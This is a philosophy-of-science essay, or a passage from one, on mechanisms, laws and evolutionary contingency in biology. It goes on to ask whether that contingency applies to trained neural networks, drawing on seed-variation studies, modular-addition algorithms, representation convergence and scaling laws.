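Craver and Kaiser (2013), in *Mechanisms and Laws*, reply that no mechanist has denied that biologists rely on generalizations. Biologists need them to describe a phenomenon, design an experiment or apply a finding to a new case. If Leuridan means only this, they say, his claim is true but uninteresting. The stronger claim, that one thing can cause another only if a law connects them, would be interesting, but they think he has not proved it.

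They give two examples to cast doubt on the stronger claim. The first is a universe with only two billiard balls, which collide once and fly apart. Whether the balls affected each other seems to be a fact about that collision alone. In the second, neurons A and B are both connected to neuron C. If only one of them fires, C has a 50% chance of firing, and C never fires unless A or B does. If A and B both fire and C then fires, the cause might be A, B or both, and the probabilities do not determine which.

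A believer in laws could answer that the laws of mechanics would hold even in a universe with a single collision. Leuridan cannot easily give this answer, because he takes laws to be descriptions of regularities, and one collision is hardly a regularity. Craver and Kaiser claim only that Leuridan has given no argument against the view that causation is independent of regularities. They do not insist on that view themselves.

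They are less convincing about randomized experiments. They point out that randomizing takes some causal knowledge, because a survey of homelessness that picked street addresses at random would miss people without an address. That is true, but Leuridan only needs to show that researchers can establish that a drug works without knowing how.

Andersen, in *Mechanisms, Laws, and Regularities*, argues that Leuridan treats "regularity" and "law" as the same thing. On Andersen's view, laws describe regularities and mechanisms explain them. Geneticists had regular patterns of inheritance to investigate before they knew how chromosomes produced them. Cartwright, Pemberton and Wieten, in *Mechanisms, laws and explanation*, also use mechanisms to explain regular behaviour, but trace that behaviour to principles that govern the arranged parts.

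The substantive question is whether a mechanism has to be regular, but much of this dispute is about whether to call "vesicles empty when calcium enters" a law.

### Mechanisms that usually fail, or run only once

The philosopher Jim Bogen pointed out in 2005 that transmitter release at many synapses fails more often than it succeeds, and that nobody had found any difference in background conditions to account for the failures. This is awkward for the 2000 definition, which requires a mechanism to work in the same way at least most of the time but has the synapse as its main example. Bogen concluded that mechanists should drop the requirement, and Machamer came to agree.

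Unreliable parts can make up a reliable system. Suppose a neuron has 50 release sites, and each independently releases transmitter only 10% of the time. The chance that all 50 fail is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, so at least one site releases transmitter about 99.5% of the time.

Leuridan replies to Bogen that a steady 10% chance is a regularity, though a weak one. Craver and Kaiser object that, on this usage, even a mechanism that works once in a million tries counts as regular. But a process whose success rate changed unpredictably from day to day would presumably fail Leuridan's test, which weakens their objection. For an experimenter, a reproducible success rate matters more than a high one, because without it the mechanism's effects are hard to tell from accidents.

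Andersen's *The Case for Regularity in Mechanistic Causal Explanation* (2011) keeps the requirement that mechanisms be regular, but distinguishes several kinds of regularity, which differ in degree and in where in the mechanism they occur. According to Krickel's *A Regularist Approach to Mechanistic Type-Level Explanation*, a mechanism can usually fail and still count as regular for Andersen if researchers can identify what interfered when it failed, or if it succeeds in a consistent percentage of cases. Andersen requires regularity because neuroscientists want to explain what happens when neurons fire in general, not a single firing of one neuron.

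Krickel objects that some mechanisms meet neither condition, and that Andersen does not explain why a mechanism that rarely produces a phenomenon should explain it. Krickel proposes that a general explanation is true if at least one of two comparisons holds:

- The mechanism produces this phenomenon more often than it produces any other.
- The phenomenon results from this mechanism more often than from any other cause.

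Paresis, a brain disease, meets the second condition. Most people with syphilis never develop it, but nobody develops it without syphilis. An unreliable synapse also meets the condition, since calcium entry often fails to trigger transmitter release but is usually the cause when release does occur.

Neither Andersen's conditions nor Krickel's help with a mechanism that runs only once. Leuridan doubts that this is a mechanism in the relevant sense and would call it a chain of events. Craver and Kaiser reply that excluding such cases makes his first claim true by definition. Researchers do look for the mechanisms behind single events, such as the origin of one species or the arrival of AIDS in South Korea.

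In Lenski's experiment, only one of the 12 populations of bacteria evolved the ability to eat citrate, so the process as a whole was not regular, but its parts were. If the transporter gene had behaved unpredictably from cell to cell, researchers could not have learned what it did by inserting it into other bacteria. So Leuridan seems to be wrong that the whole mechanism must be regular, but right that biologists need regular parts to discover how it works. A mechanism with no regular parts may be possible, but as Craver and Kaiser admit, we might never know about it.

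### Which causes, parts and levels to describe

Franklin-Hall argues that the new mechanists have not said what distinguishes a good explanation from a bad one. Suppose we want to know why a neuron releases neurotransmitter when other neurons expose it to neurotransmitter. The standard answer describes receptors, ions, channels and vesicles. Franklin-Hall constructs three others, which also describe organized parts and say nothing false:

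- When neurotransmitter binds to a receptor, the nearby membrane vibrates slightly. The vibration has no effect on what follows, but it regularly precedes the entry of calcium, which precedes release.
- One can divide the neuron into four chunks from end to end. Exposure changes the first chunk, which changes the second, and so on to the fourth, which releases neurotransmitter.
- One can describe the motion of every atom in the neuron.

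Mechanists want to reject all three, and Franklin-Hall asks on what grounds. Bogen and Machamer would say that the vibration is not a productive activity. But they also say that productive activities have nothing informative in common, so their only remaining ground is that scientists recognize some activities as productive and not others. Craver and Glennan do better by borrowing Woodward's account of causes, on which the vibration does not count as a cause because stopping it would not stop the release. Franklin-Hall accepts this but notes that the mechanists' own theory did not supply the answer. That is a minor complaint, because a theory of explanation can reasonably borrow its account of causation.

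The quarter-neurons are harder to exclude. Instruments can detect them, they exist in healthy neurons, and changing one changes the next. They also pass Craver's test of mutual manipulability, because disabling a quarter stops the release and exposing the neuron to neurotransmitter changes the quarter. Allowing only the parts that scientists normally use would exclude them, but Franklin-Hall objects that this only describes what scientists do, without explaining why they are right.

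Many mechanists say that an explanation should describe the level just below the phenomenon. They define that level by the mechanism's parts, so they first need to say what counts as a part. They also need to explain why going down one level would improve an explanation but going all the way down to atoms would not improve it further.

Mechanists have part of an answer. Hochstein reports in *Mechanistic Mayhem* that Craver and David Kaplan think adding details improves an explanation only if the details are relevant. The exact positions of most atoms make no difference to whether the neuron releases neurotransmitter, so one can leave them out. Woodward's approach also helps with the quarter-neurons, because one can use the standard account, but not the account in terms of quarters, to work out what would happen if the surrounding fluid contained no calcium or if pufferfish toxin blocked the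 sodium channels.

Together these two tests favour the standard account, but they do not identify one explanation that is best for every purpose. A chemist designing a drug to block the channel may need to know the positions of particular atoms. Franklin-Hall calls this general approach of looking for the factors that make a difference the mechanists' most promising answer about levels, but has criticized it elsewhere. The approach probably works only after someone has specified what they want to explain and which changes interest them. If so, the choice of parts and levels depends partly on people's purposes, which is a problem only for someone who expected nature alone to determine it.

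### Natural selection as a mechanism

Biologists often call natural selection a mechanism of evolution. The philosophers Robert Skipper and Roberta Millstein argued in 2005 that it does not fit the 2000 definition of a mechanism, because it lacks the required organization, continuity and regularity.

The finches of the Galápagos island of Daphne Major illustrate the difficulty. During a drought in 1977, small, soft seeds became scarce, and most of the medium ground finches died. Birds with deeper beaks, which could crack larger seeds, survived more often, and the next generation had deeper beaks on average. Unlike the receptors and vesicles in a synapse, the finches had no fixed positions or roles. The change in average beak depth resulted from many separate lives and deaths, and one stage did not produce the next in the way that calcium entry triggers neurotransmitter release. Chance also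 affected which birds died, so a second drought of the same kind might have had a different result.

Benjamin Barros replied in 2008 that natural selection is a mechanism that operates at two levels, individuals and populations, and that its regularity is statistical. A comparison with a gas can answer the point about organization. The molecules of a gas in a container have no fixed places either, but their random motion and collisions with the walls explain why halving the volume at constant temperature doubles the pressure. Mechanists who accept the looser, minimal definition of a mechanism count this random motion as a kind of organization, because the pressure depends on it.

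On that definition, what happened to the finches clearly had a mechanism. It is less clear whether natural selection in general is a single type of mechanism, as protein synthesis is. When bacteria evolve resistance to an antibiotic, the parts are molecular pumps and drug molecules, which have little in common with beaks and seeds. A schema covering both cases could include little more than the fact that some variants reproduce more than others and pass on their traits. Most of what biologists can add at that level of generality is mathematics, such as equations for how fast the better variant spreads.

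### Explanations that leave out most of the parts

Some explanations in biology do not describe a mechanism in any detail. Homing pigeons find their way on sunny days by using the sun as a compass. Biologists tested this by keeping pigeons in a windowless room where the light came on at midnight and went off at noon, which set their internal clocks about six hours ahead. When released in sunshine, the birds flew about 90 degrees to the left of the homeward direction, as expected, since the sun's direction changes by an average of about 15 degrees an hour, or 90 degrees in six hours. On cloudy days the altered clock made no difference, but magnets around the birds' necks disoriented them, which suggests that they also have a magnetic compass. These experiments help explain how pigeons get home, even though they did not identify the parts of either compass.

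Hochstein describes several other kinds of explanation that philosophers have offered as alternatives to mechanisms. Mazviita Chirimuuta argues that neuroscientists sometimes explain a circuit by showing that it computes something efficiently. For instance, neighbouring points in a scene usually have similar brightness, so instead of sending the values 101, 102, 101 and 103, a circuit could send 101 followed by the changes +1, −1 and +2. These smaller numbers take less capacity to transmit. The same reasoning applies to circuits built from quite different cells.

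Other explanations depend on the structure of a network. Suppose 1,000 cells form a ring and each can signal only to its two neighbours. A signal then needs 500 steps to reach the opposite side. If one more cell connects to all the others, no two cells are more than two steps apart. Philippe Huneman argues that adding details about the parts can make such an explanation worse, because the details obscure the structure it depends on.

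Leuridan makes a similar point about ants, bees and wasps, which all divide labour within their colonies but by different mechanisms. Someone who described each mechanism separately could miss what the colonies have in common.

Craver, Kaplan and others reply that these are abstract descriptions of mechanisms. A diagram of a network omits what the cells are made of, but it shows which parts affect which others, and cutting a connection would change how the system behaves. This reply seems right for the network, and it also fits the pigeons if one treats "sun compass" as a placeholder for parts biologists have yet to describe.

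The reply works less well for efficiency. The fact that a circuit saves capacity does not explain how the circuit works. It explains why the circuit exists only if natural selection or learning favoured the saving. If several circuits would have been equally efficient, efficiency does not explain why the animal has this one. Hochstein adds that a computation's efficiency depends on the hardware that carries it out, so neuroscientists need to know something about the mechanism to tell whether an explanation based on efficiency applies. He concludes that a model can rightly leave out the mechanism's parts, but that such models explain better when other research has revealed what those parts do.

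The reply fails for some purely mathematical explanations. For example, Euler's theorem implies that a closed shell of hexagons and pentagons must have exactly 12 pentagons, so no change to a virus's proteins could produce one with 11. A mechanism explains how the proteins come together, but not why there have to be 12 pentagons.

### Extending a mechanism to new species

Mechanists can accept everything Beatty says about contingency. Craver and Kaiser cite his thesis as one reason mechanists think strict laws have little application in biology. A mechanism can explain every case in which it occurs, but how widely it occurs depends on how evolution happened to go. Even a complete description of the lac operon in *E. coli* would not have shown biologists how many other genes and organisms work the same way.

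This is why a mechanist needs a separate account of how to extend findings to new species. Craver and Kaiser argue that pragmatic laws are no substitute for one, because saying that a regularity found in fruit flies is stable enough to hold in mice assumes what needs evidence. Craver and Kaiser offer two strategies instead.

The first comes from the philosopher Daniel Steel, who recommends comparing the two species at the stages where their mechanisms are most likely to differ. Checking a late stage is often efficient, because important earlier differences tend to show up there. Suppose a chemical causes cancer in rats after the liver converts it into a substance that damages DNA. A toxicologist could check whether human liver cells produce the same substance, without first comparing every enzyme involved.

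The second strategy, which Bechtel has defended, relies on common descent. If a mechanism is ancient and many species have inherited it, a related species probably has it too, perhaps with modifications. This is only a presumption. Thomas Hunt Morgan's group used a fruit fly species to study crossing over, in which paired chromosomes exchange segments. Crossing over turned out to be widespread in other species, but it does not normally occur in males of that species.

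Even when two species have the same parts, the rest of the organism may change the outcome. The epidemiologist Austin Bradford Hill noted in 1965 that arsenic causes skin cancer in humans but that nobody had been able to demonstrate this in any other animal. A mechanist who extends an explanation to another species therefore needs evidence that the species has the relevant parts and that nothing else in the organism blocks or reverses their effect.

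It is harder to say how much checking is enough. If researchers had to work out the whole mechanism in the new species, the original finding would save them little effort. But if they check only a few stages, they need to know which stages tend to vary, which requires studying how the mechanism has evolved in different lineages.

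## Whether the contingency argument carries over to trained neural networks

An explanation of how one trained network performs a task may not hold for the next network, much as a biologist's explanation of one species may not hold for an unstudied one. If Beatty's argument applies to gradient descent as well as to evolution, nothing guarantees that the explanation will carry over. But Reydon (2025), in *The Scope of Evolutionary Thinking*, warns that an analogy alone does not justify using an evolutionary explanation in another field. One must also examine what the two fields study and show that these things are similar enough for the same kind of explanation to work.

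### Beatty's premises applied to training

Beatty first separates distinctively biological generalizations from those of mathematics, physics or chemistry. We can sort generalizations about networks in a similar way. A network with 59 output units can give at most 59 different answers because of its design, whatever its weights are. But many language models (networks that learn to predict the next word in a text) contain a part that nobody designed, which picks out the previous word. Reydon thinks evolutionary explanations are meant for features that human design cannot fully explain. A network's weights are such features, since engineers choose the design, the data and the loss but leave the weights to training.

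Beatty's next premise is that a biological generalization holds as widely as it does because of evolution. It seems clearly true that a generalization about trained networks likewise holds as widely as it does because of training. The weights are random at first, and the part that picks out the previous word develops in one model after another because it lowers the loss.

Weak contingency carries over too. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) studied 50 training runs of the Pythia language models, with ten random seeds for each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights. In every size but the largest, accuracy on test questions fell for a while between about step 10,000 and step 100,000, although the models were still learning from the same collection of text. Training on new data could change a model much more. But a developer can stop training and keep the weights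 as they are, and then whatever is true of the network stays true. Biologists can do this with a frozen sample of bacteria, but not with a living species.

Strong contingency is harder to assess, because gradient descent differs from natural selection in several ways that affect it.

### How gradient descent differs from natural selection

Gradient descent follows a computed slope, so it has no counterpart to random mutation, Beatty's first source of strong contingency. But training has other random elements. The initial weights are random, and each step usually measures the loss on a small batch of examples, so the order of the data affects the path training takes.

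A training run also usually has a single lineage and no population. A culture of bacteria contains many variants at once, and a better one can displace the rest. A network can only move downhill from its present weights, so its starting point may matter more. Suppose that a tiny network multiplies its input by one weight, u, and then by another, v. With u = 1 and v = 6, or with u = 2 and v = 3, it turns an input of 1 into 6. If the desired output is 7, the loss is

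(uv − 7)²

One step of gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.01 changes the first network's output to about 6.74 and the second's to about 6.26. So two networks that do exactly the same job can still learn differently. Similarly, versions of the BCL-2 proteins that bound the same partners did not all evolve equally well afterwards.

The most unusual difference is that researchers can repeat a training run. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers also know the equations that govern training and can record every weight and gradient during it. A run repeated with the same program, data and random seed should in principle end with the same weights. In practice, parallel processors may add numbers in a different order, which can change the rounding. *Variance-Adaptive Muon* (2026) reports eight reruns with unchanged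 seeds in which the loss stayed within 0.0029 of the original.

Testing training for contingency is more informative if the design, the data and the settings are fixed and the random seed varies. If the seed is instead counted as part of the starting point, the same start always leads to the same result, and one could conclude that training has no strong contingency. But a law that covers only one seed is as narrow as Sober's conditional law with every initial condition written into it. Changing only the order of the data is the nearest thing to replaying evolution from one ancestor. Changing the initial weights is more like starting from different ancestors, so it tests for dependence on history.

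Functional equivalence, Beatty's other source of strong contingency, also exists in networks. If one swaps two units in a layer and moves all their connections with them, the network computes the same function. A layer of ten units has 3,628,800 possible orders, and a layer of a thousand has more than 10²⁵⁰⁰. These orders differ only in how the units are labelled, so they rule out a law that the seventh unit detects edges but not a law that some unit does. How far Beatty's argument applies to networks depends on whether they still differ when one ignores the order of their units.

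### Restarting training from a checkpoint

Lenski's group revived frozen bacteria to find out when the ability to use citrate had become more likely. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, did something similar with networks that classify images. They trained a network for a certain number of steps, copied it, and trained both copies to the end on the same images, but in different random orders and with different random alterations to the images. They then mixed the two sets of final weights, W₁ and W₂, in various proportions:

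αW₁ + (1 − α)W₂

They measured the mixture's error rate at 30 values of α between 0 and 1. If it rose by less than 2 percentage points along the way, they counted the copies as having reached the same solution.

When the copies separated at the very start, only the smallest network passed. For the others, some mixtures did no better than guessing. But the small ResNet-20 passed if the copies separated after 3% of training, and the larger ResNet-50 passed after 20%. In two networks, the team gave every copy a full-length run and got the same results, so later copies did not pass just because they had less time to drift apart. Early training therefore seems to be the main period when the order of the data affects which solution a network reaches.

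However, copies that fail this test may differ in little more than how their units are labelled. Suppose that two units have weights of 2 and 8 in one network, and 8 and 2 in an otherwise identical network with the units swapped. Averaging the networks gives both units a weight of 5, which may ruin the network even though the two originals work identically. The copies did have similar accuracy. Across three sets of initial weights, ResNet-20 classified 91.7% of images correctly, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. One has to look inside networks that perform equally well to find out whether they also work the same way.

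### Two ways to add on a clock

Researchers have done this most thoroughly for modular addition, which is addition on a clock face: 10 o'clock plus 3 hours is 1 o'clock. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small networks to add on a clock with 59 hours. Many of the networks represented each number as a point on a circle, and Zhong and colleagues concluded that they then used one of two algorithms. On an ordinary clock, where each hour takes up 30 degrees, these would add 1 and 4 as follows:

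- The clock algorithm adds the angles. 30 plus 120 is 150 degrees, which is the position of 5.
- The pizza algorithm finds the point halfway between the two numbers, which lies in the direction of 75 degrees. The halfway point for 2 and 3 lies in the same direction, and the one for 8 and 9 (which also make 5 o'clock) lies exactly opposite. All pairs that add up to 5 have their halfway points on this one line through the centre, and each other answer has a line of its own. The network picks the answer whose line is nearest, as if it were looking for the right pair of pizza slices.

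The pizza algorithm has trouble with numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The point halfway between 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the point halfway between 2 and 8, although the answers are 8 and 10. With 59 hours, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some come close, so the networks combined several circles with the numbers in different orders. One pizza network got 32.8% of its answers right with a single circle and 91.4% with three.

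Which algorithm a network learned depended largely on its design. The clock algorithm requires multiplication, which a network can do with attention, a mechanism that adjusts how much each input contributes. The pizza algorithm needs only absolute values, which ordinary units compute easily. Zhong and colleagues found that networks mostly learned the clock algorithm when attention was strong, and mostly the pizza algorithm when attention was weak or the layers were wide. This looks more like dependence on history than strong contingency, since the networks started with different designs.

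The networks varied more than the two names suggest. Only about 34% of the one-layer networks and 6 to 12% of the deeper ones met a strict test for circular arrangement. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) nevertheless describes the circle as a robust regularity across studies of modular addition. Perhaps the other studies used settings that favour circles, or applied a less strict test.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) have since argued, in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, that the two algorithms are versions of one abstract algorithm, which resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem. This theorem identifies a number from its remainders. For example, 5 is the only whole number below 12 that leaves 2 when divided by 3 and 1 when divided by 4. In the networks, each unit's activity rises and falls a certain number of times around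 the clock, so the unit is active for some possible answers and not for others. Units with different frequencies are active for different groups of answers, and the correct answer gets the most support overall. The theory predicts that the number of frequencies a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of hours. Counts from clock, pizza and simpler networks fitted this prediction closely.

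This outcome is not mathematically necessary. A network can solve the task with a single frequency, though training rarely produces one that does, and some one-layer designs use every possible frequency. The regularity therefore depends on training and design, as Beatty would expect of a product of evolution. The particular frequencies also vary. When the number of hours is prime, as 59 is, relabelling the numbers can turn any frequency into any other, so no frequency is better suited to the task than another.

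Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, found that across 703 trained networks, the designs that were thought to produce clocks and pizzas learned almost the same representation, a disc like the pizza's. Even a clock network from the original study had the disc. They conclude that the pure clock algorithm is possible in theory but does not occur naturally. A design that kept the two input numbers separate learned a doughnut-shaped arrangement instead, and the disc is a flattened version of it.

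The two papers share their lead authors, so the second is not independent confirmation of the first, and both study a single task. If they are right, the best-known example of functional equivalence in networks came partly from how researchers described those networks. But the networks were not identical. As with Wong's falcon, the answer depends on the level of detail. The abstract algorithm repeats across networks, the shape of the representation varies with the network's design, and the frequencies vary more freely.

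### Language models trained from many seeds

Most language models are too large and do too many things for anyone to describe their whole algorithm, but researchers can compare models trained from different seeds. In the Pythia runs, van der Wal and colleagues found that models of the same size usually reached similar accuracy. Only two of the 50 runs were clear outliers. Both used the largest model size, and their loss spiked suddenly during training.

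But models with the same score often gave different answers. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement between seeds with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and found that it was only about 0.5. On questions with four options, where two models would agree 25% of the time by chance, this means they agree about 62.5% of the time. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the probabilities that models give to the next word. Early in training, models with different seeds became more alike and then diverged sharply. Larger models slowly converged again, but small ones never did. Models agreed more reliably on common words and grammatical words such as "the" than on rare words and words with more content.

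The internal parts show a similar mixture. An attention head is a part of a language model that selects which earlier words to use. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) reports that heads that pick out the previous word tend to appear around training step 1,000 whatever the random seed, but their location varies from seed to seed. Heads in the same layer can swap places without effect, as units can, but networks whose heads form in different layers differ in structure.

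Some abilities appear in one training run and not in another. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether the Pythia models could continue a repeated sequence of numbers. Some of the smaller models never learned to, and others learned at very different times. All ten runs succeeded at 160 million weights, as did all ten at 410 million. Ten successes in ten runs are still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 26% (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). The team could also make an ability appear earlier by copying the relevant attention patterns from a later checkpoint into an earlier one, so the timing seems to depend on when the model happens to learn these patterns.

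Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, used many more seeds. They took a language model with half a billion weights, Qwen2.5-0.5B, replaced the weights of its last attention layer and its output layer with random ones, and trained it further on news text mixed with multiple-choice questions. They did this 80 times for each mixture. When 10% of the data was questions, the runs split into two groups. One group scored near zero because it failed to answer in the right format, and the other scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. When the share of questions was above 20%, all 80 runs learned the format, and a model three times the size learned it reliably even at 10%. This resembles the citrate experiments, in which an ability that was rare under one feeding schedule evolved repeatedly under another, although these runs were not quite full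 replays because they started with most of their weights in common.

Chance also affects conclusions about training methods. Several teams have tried training a model briefly on an artificial language before ordinary text. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports results for models with 3 billion weights, trained with three random seeds. Average test scores without the extra training were 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5, and the extra training added 1.7 to 1.9 points each time. But its effect on a grammar test ranged from a loss of 0.3 points to a gain of 0.9. *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (2026) reports that in smaller models covering several languages, the same method sometimes helped in one run and hurt in another. In Woodward's terms, a method's effect on the average score can be invariant across seeds even when its effect on a particular skill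 is not.

In most of these studies, the seed changes both the initial weights and the order of the data. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) varies the two separately for one size of Pythia model and examines which kinds of text contribute most at each stage of training. The pattern was broadly the same whichever factor changed, though perhaps a little more sensitive to data order.

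*Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) has the closest counterpart to the experiment of Xie and colleagues, who evolved several ancestral proteins several times each. It pairs the initial weights from each of ten seeds with the data order from each of the same seeds, which required 90 new training runs. It then measures how well each model generalized after fine-tuning, a further round of training on a narrower task. A seed's original score barely correlated with how its initial weights did with other data orders (−0.12) or how its data order did with other initial weights (0.02). Good results came from particular combinations, much as the effect of a mutation can depend on which other mutations are present. Each combination ran only once, so the size of this interaction is uncertain. In a separate experiment with seven seeds for the original training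 and 14 for fine-tuning, the original seed accounted for 89.9% of the variation.

### Whether representations converge

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that as networks improve, their representations (the lists of numbers they compute internally for each input) become more alike, even if some networks learn from pictures and others from text. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis because they thought the networks were converging on a shared statistical model of reality. If they are right, the outcome of training would be much less contingent than the outcome of evolution.

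Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that the evidence depends on how one measures similarity. Global measures compare the overall arrangement of the inputs, including the distances between them. Local measures compare only which inputs are near each other. For example, one can find a picture's ten nearest neighbours in a vision model and count how many of their captions are among the ten nearest to its own caption in a language model. With 1,024 picture-caption pairs, the expected overlap by chance is 10/1,023, or about 1%.

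For global measures, the score that unrelated networks get by chance is often much higher, and it rises with the length of the lists of numbers, so larger networks can score as more alike when they are not. Researchers who report the best match between any two layers also have more chances to find a high score in deeper networks. Gröger and colleagues corrected for both problems by repeatedly shuffling the captions so that they no longer matched their pictures, recomputing the scores each time, and counting only similarity above what shuffling usually produced.

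They applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. On a standard global measure of similarity, the correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45. When similarity was measured by shared nearest neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks converge on which things are near each other, but not on how far apart they are.

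Later work suggests that even this agreement is fairly coarse. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that only about 5% of it remains if the neighbours' degrees of similarity must also match closely across models. According to *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), Koepke and colleagues found that the overlap falls sharply on larger test sets if the number of neighbours stays the same, but not if that number grows in proportion. Among a thousand pictures, the ten nearest neighbours of a dog might be other dogs. Among a million, they might be dogs of the same breed in the same pose, and may differ from one model to another.

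Some of the remaining similarity probably reflects common origin. Developers reuse one another's designs and train on overlapping data. Some of the vision models in the comparison, the CLIP models, had also learned from language, because they were trained on pictures with captions. A feature shared by many related systems, like the genetic code, is weak evidence that an unrelated system would have it. But common origin doesn't easily explain why agreement increases with ability, since weaker and stronger language models in the same family have similar designs and data.

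### The levels at which outcomes repeat

For a fixed design and data set, average accuracy usually repeats from seed to seed, as do the broad stages of training and some kinds of internal parts. Across different designs and kinds of data, the better networks also represent roughly the same things as similar. Exact weights, the location of parts, many individual answers, and abilities that a model is only just large enough to learn all vary. Biologists found a similar gradient, with fitness the most repeatable outcome and exact mutations the least. Beatty's third premise therefore seems to hold for most claims about the details of trained networks, but is much less secure for claims about their average performance.

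Larger models were more consistent than smaller ones in several of these studies, which might mean that contingency matters less as networks grow. The evidence is limited because training large models many times is too expensive. The Pythia runs stop at 410 million weights, and the comparison at 3 billion has only three seeds. The largest commercial models are far bigger, and outsiders can usually study only one trained version of each.

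This matters when someone uses a network to learn about the world. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) gives the example of a model trained on disease data. Researchers might find the parts that produce its predictions and take them as an account of the disease. Unless the same parts appear when they retrain the model with other seeds, the researchers may have learned only how one training run happened to turn out.

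## Regularities of neural network training proposed as laws

Researchers could retrain networks much less if they had generalizations that held regardless of the random seed. Simon and colleagues argue that researchers have begun to find some, and that these will grow into a mathematical theory of training. They call this theory learning mechanics, after the branches of physics that study how forces move objects. In training, the gradient acts like a force that moves the network's weights in small steps.

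Researchers who propose such laws are optimistic mainly because they know the equations of training and can measure everything that happens in it. The difficulty is that billions of weights affect one another and nobody has a simple description of the data. In *Thoughts on learning mechanics*, a researcher in the field goes further and says that we already know the fundamental laws of deep learning, whereas physicists usually had to discover special cases before the general laws.

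The rule for changing a neural network's weights is a law only in a loose sense, because it holds only where someone has programmed it, and a developer can use a different rule instead. The regularities that appear when a computer applies the rule many thousands of times are better candidates for laws, since nobody programmed them.

### The case for learning mechanics

Simon and colleagues offer five lines of evidence:

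- Theorists can solve some simplified networks exactly. For example, if every layer only multiplies and adds, one can sometimes calculate the whole course of training, and the network learns the strongest patterns in the data first.
- Very large networks can be easier to describe than small ones, much as a gas is easier to describe than its separate molecules.
- Simple equations describe some overall quantities, such as the loss.
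- Theorists can work out how some training settings should change as a network grows. Developers can then find a good learning rate on a small, cheap network and use it for a much wider one.
- Different designs often perform about equally well, and their representations may converge, although the evidence for convergence depends on how one measures similarity.

The equations in the third item are the obvious candidates for laws. Simon and colleagues compare them to the laws of Kepler, Boyle and Ohm, which scientists found by measurement before anyone could derive them from deeper principles.

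They expect learning mechanics to be the physics of deep learning. Its biology would be mechanistic interpretability, which explains a trained network's behaviour by finding the internal parts and operations that produce it. Its psychology would be the study of a model's abilities, personality and goals. They also hope that learning mechanics can do for interpretability what evolution does for biology, by explaining how the parts arise. These comparisons suggest different answers about whether learning mechanics will have laws, because physics is the usual example of a science that has them, while Beatty thinks evolution is the reason biology doesn't.

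Simon and colleagues also answer several objections. One is that decades of work have produced no theory. They reply that the successful networks are recent and that major sciences usually took decades to develop. Another is that large language models are too complicated for theory, but a theory of one small piece of the training process can still be useful. A third is that we need a theory of data instead, and Simon and colleagues think we need both. They also doubt that AI will soon work out the theory without human experts, though this is more a forecast about AI research than an argument about laws.

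*Quick paper review*, posted on the forum LessWrong, finds the case that some theory exists stronger than the case that a useful one does. According to the review, learning mechanics has mostly explained facts that people already knew, and engineers report little use for it in language models. The main exception is the transfer of training settings from small networks to large ones, and much of that can also be derived from toy models. Whether the theory is useful is a separate question from whether its regularities are laws, which has to be settled for each regularity individually.

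### Scaling laws

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained language models with between 768 and 1.5 billion weights, not counting those that encode the vocabulary. When the models had plenty of data and trained for long enough, the loss followed a power law:

L = (N₀ / N)^0.076

Here N is the number of weights and N₀ is a constant, about 8.8 × 10¹³. Increasing the number of weights tenfold cuts the loss by about 16%, because 10^(−0.076) is about 0.84. A model with 100 million weights should have a loss of about 2.83, and one with a billion about 2.38. Halving the loss would take about 9,000 times as many weights. Kaplan and colleagues found similar laws for the amount of training text, with an exponent of 0.095, and for the amount of computation, with an exponent of 0.050.

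They noted that N₀ has no fundamental meaning, because it depends on how one divides text into tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads. They also noted that the trend must eventually flatten. The loss cannot fall to zero, because even a perfect model could not always guess the next word.

Researchers soon had to revise the laws. Kaplan and colleagues had concluded that a developer with ten times the computing budget should make the model about 5.4 times as large and train it on only 1.9 times as much text. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models with up to 16 billion weights. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) recounts that they concluded model size and data should grow at equal rates, or about 3.2 times each for the same tenfold increase in computing. The team used this result to build a model called Chinchilla.

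*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) traces the disagreement mainly to the small size of the 2020 models and the decision to leave out the vocabulary weights. The 2020 equation also had no term for the floor, the loss that remains however large a model gets. If the floor is 2 and the loss falls from 4 to 3, the total falls by 25% but the part above the floor halves. Published exponents can therefore differ widely just because some describe the total loss and others only the part above the floor.

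Nobody yet has a theory that reliably predicts the exponents for realistic models, though two recent attempts have had some success. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, derive the exponent for data from two measurable properties of text:

1. The statistical link between two tokens gets weaker with the distance n between them, roughly as n^(−β). A model needs more text to detect weaker links, so with P tokens of text it can use links up to a distance of about P^(1/(2β)).
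2. The more of the preceding text a model can use, the less uncertain the next token is. The uncertainty above the floor falls roughly as n^(−γ).
3. The loss above the floor should then fall as P^(−γ/(2β)).

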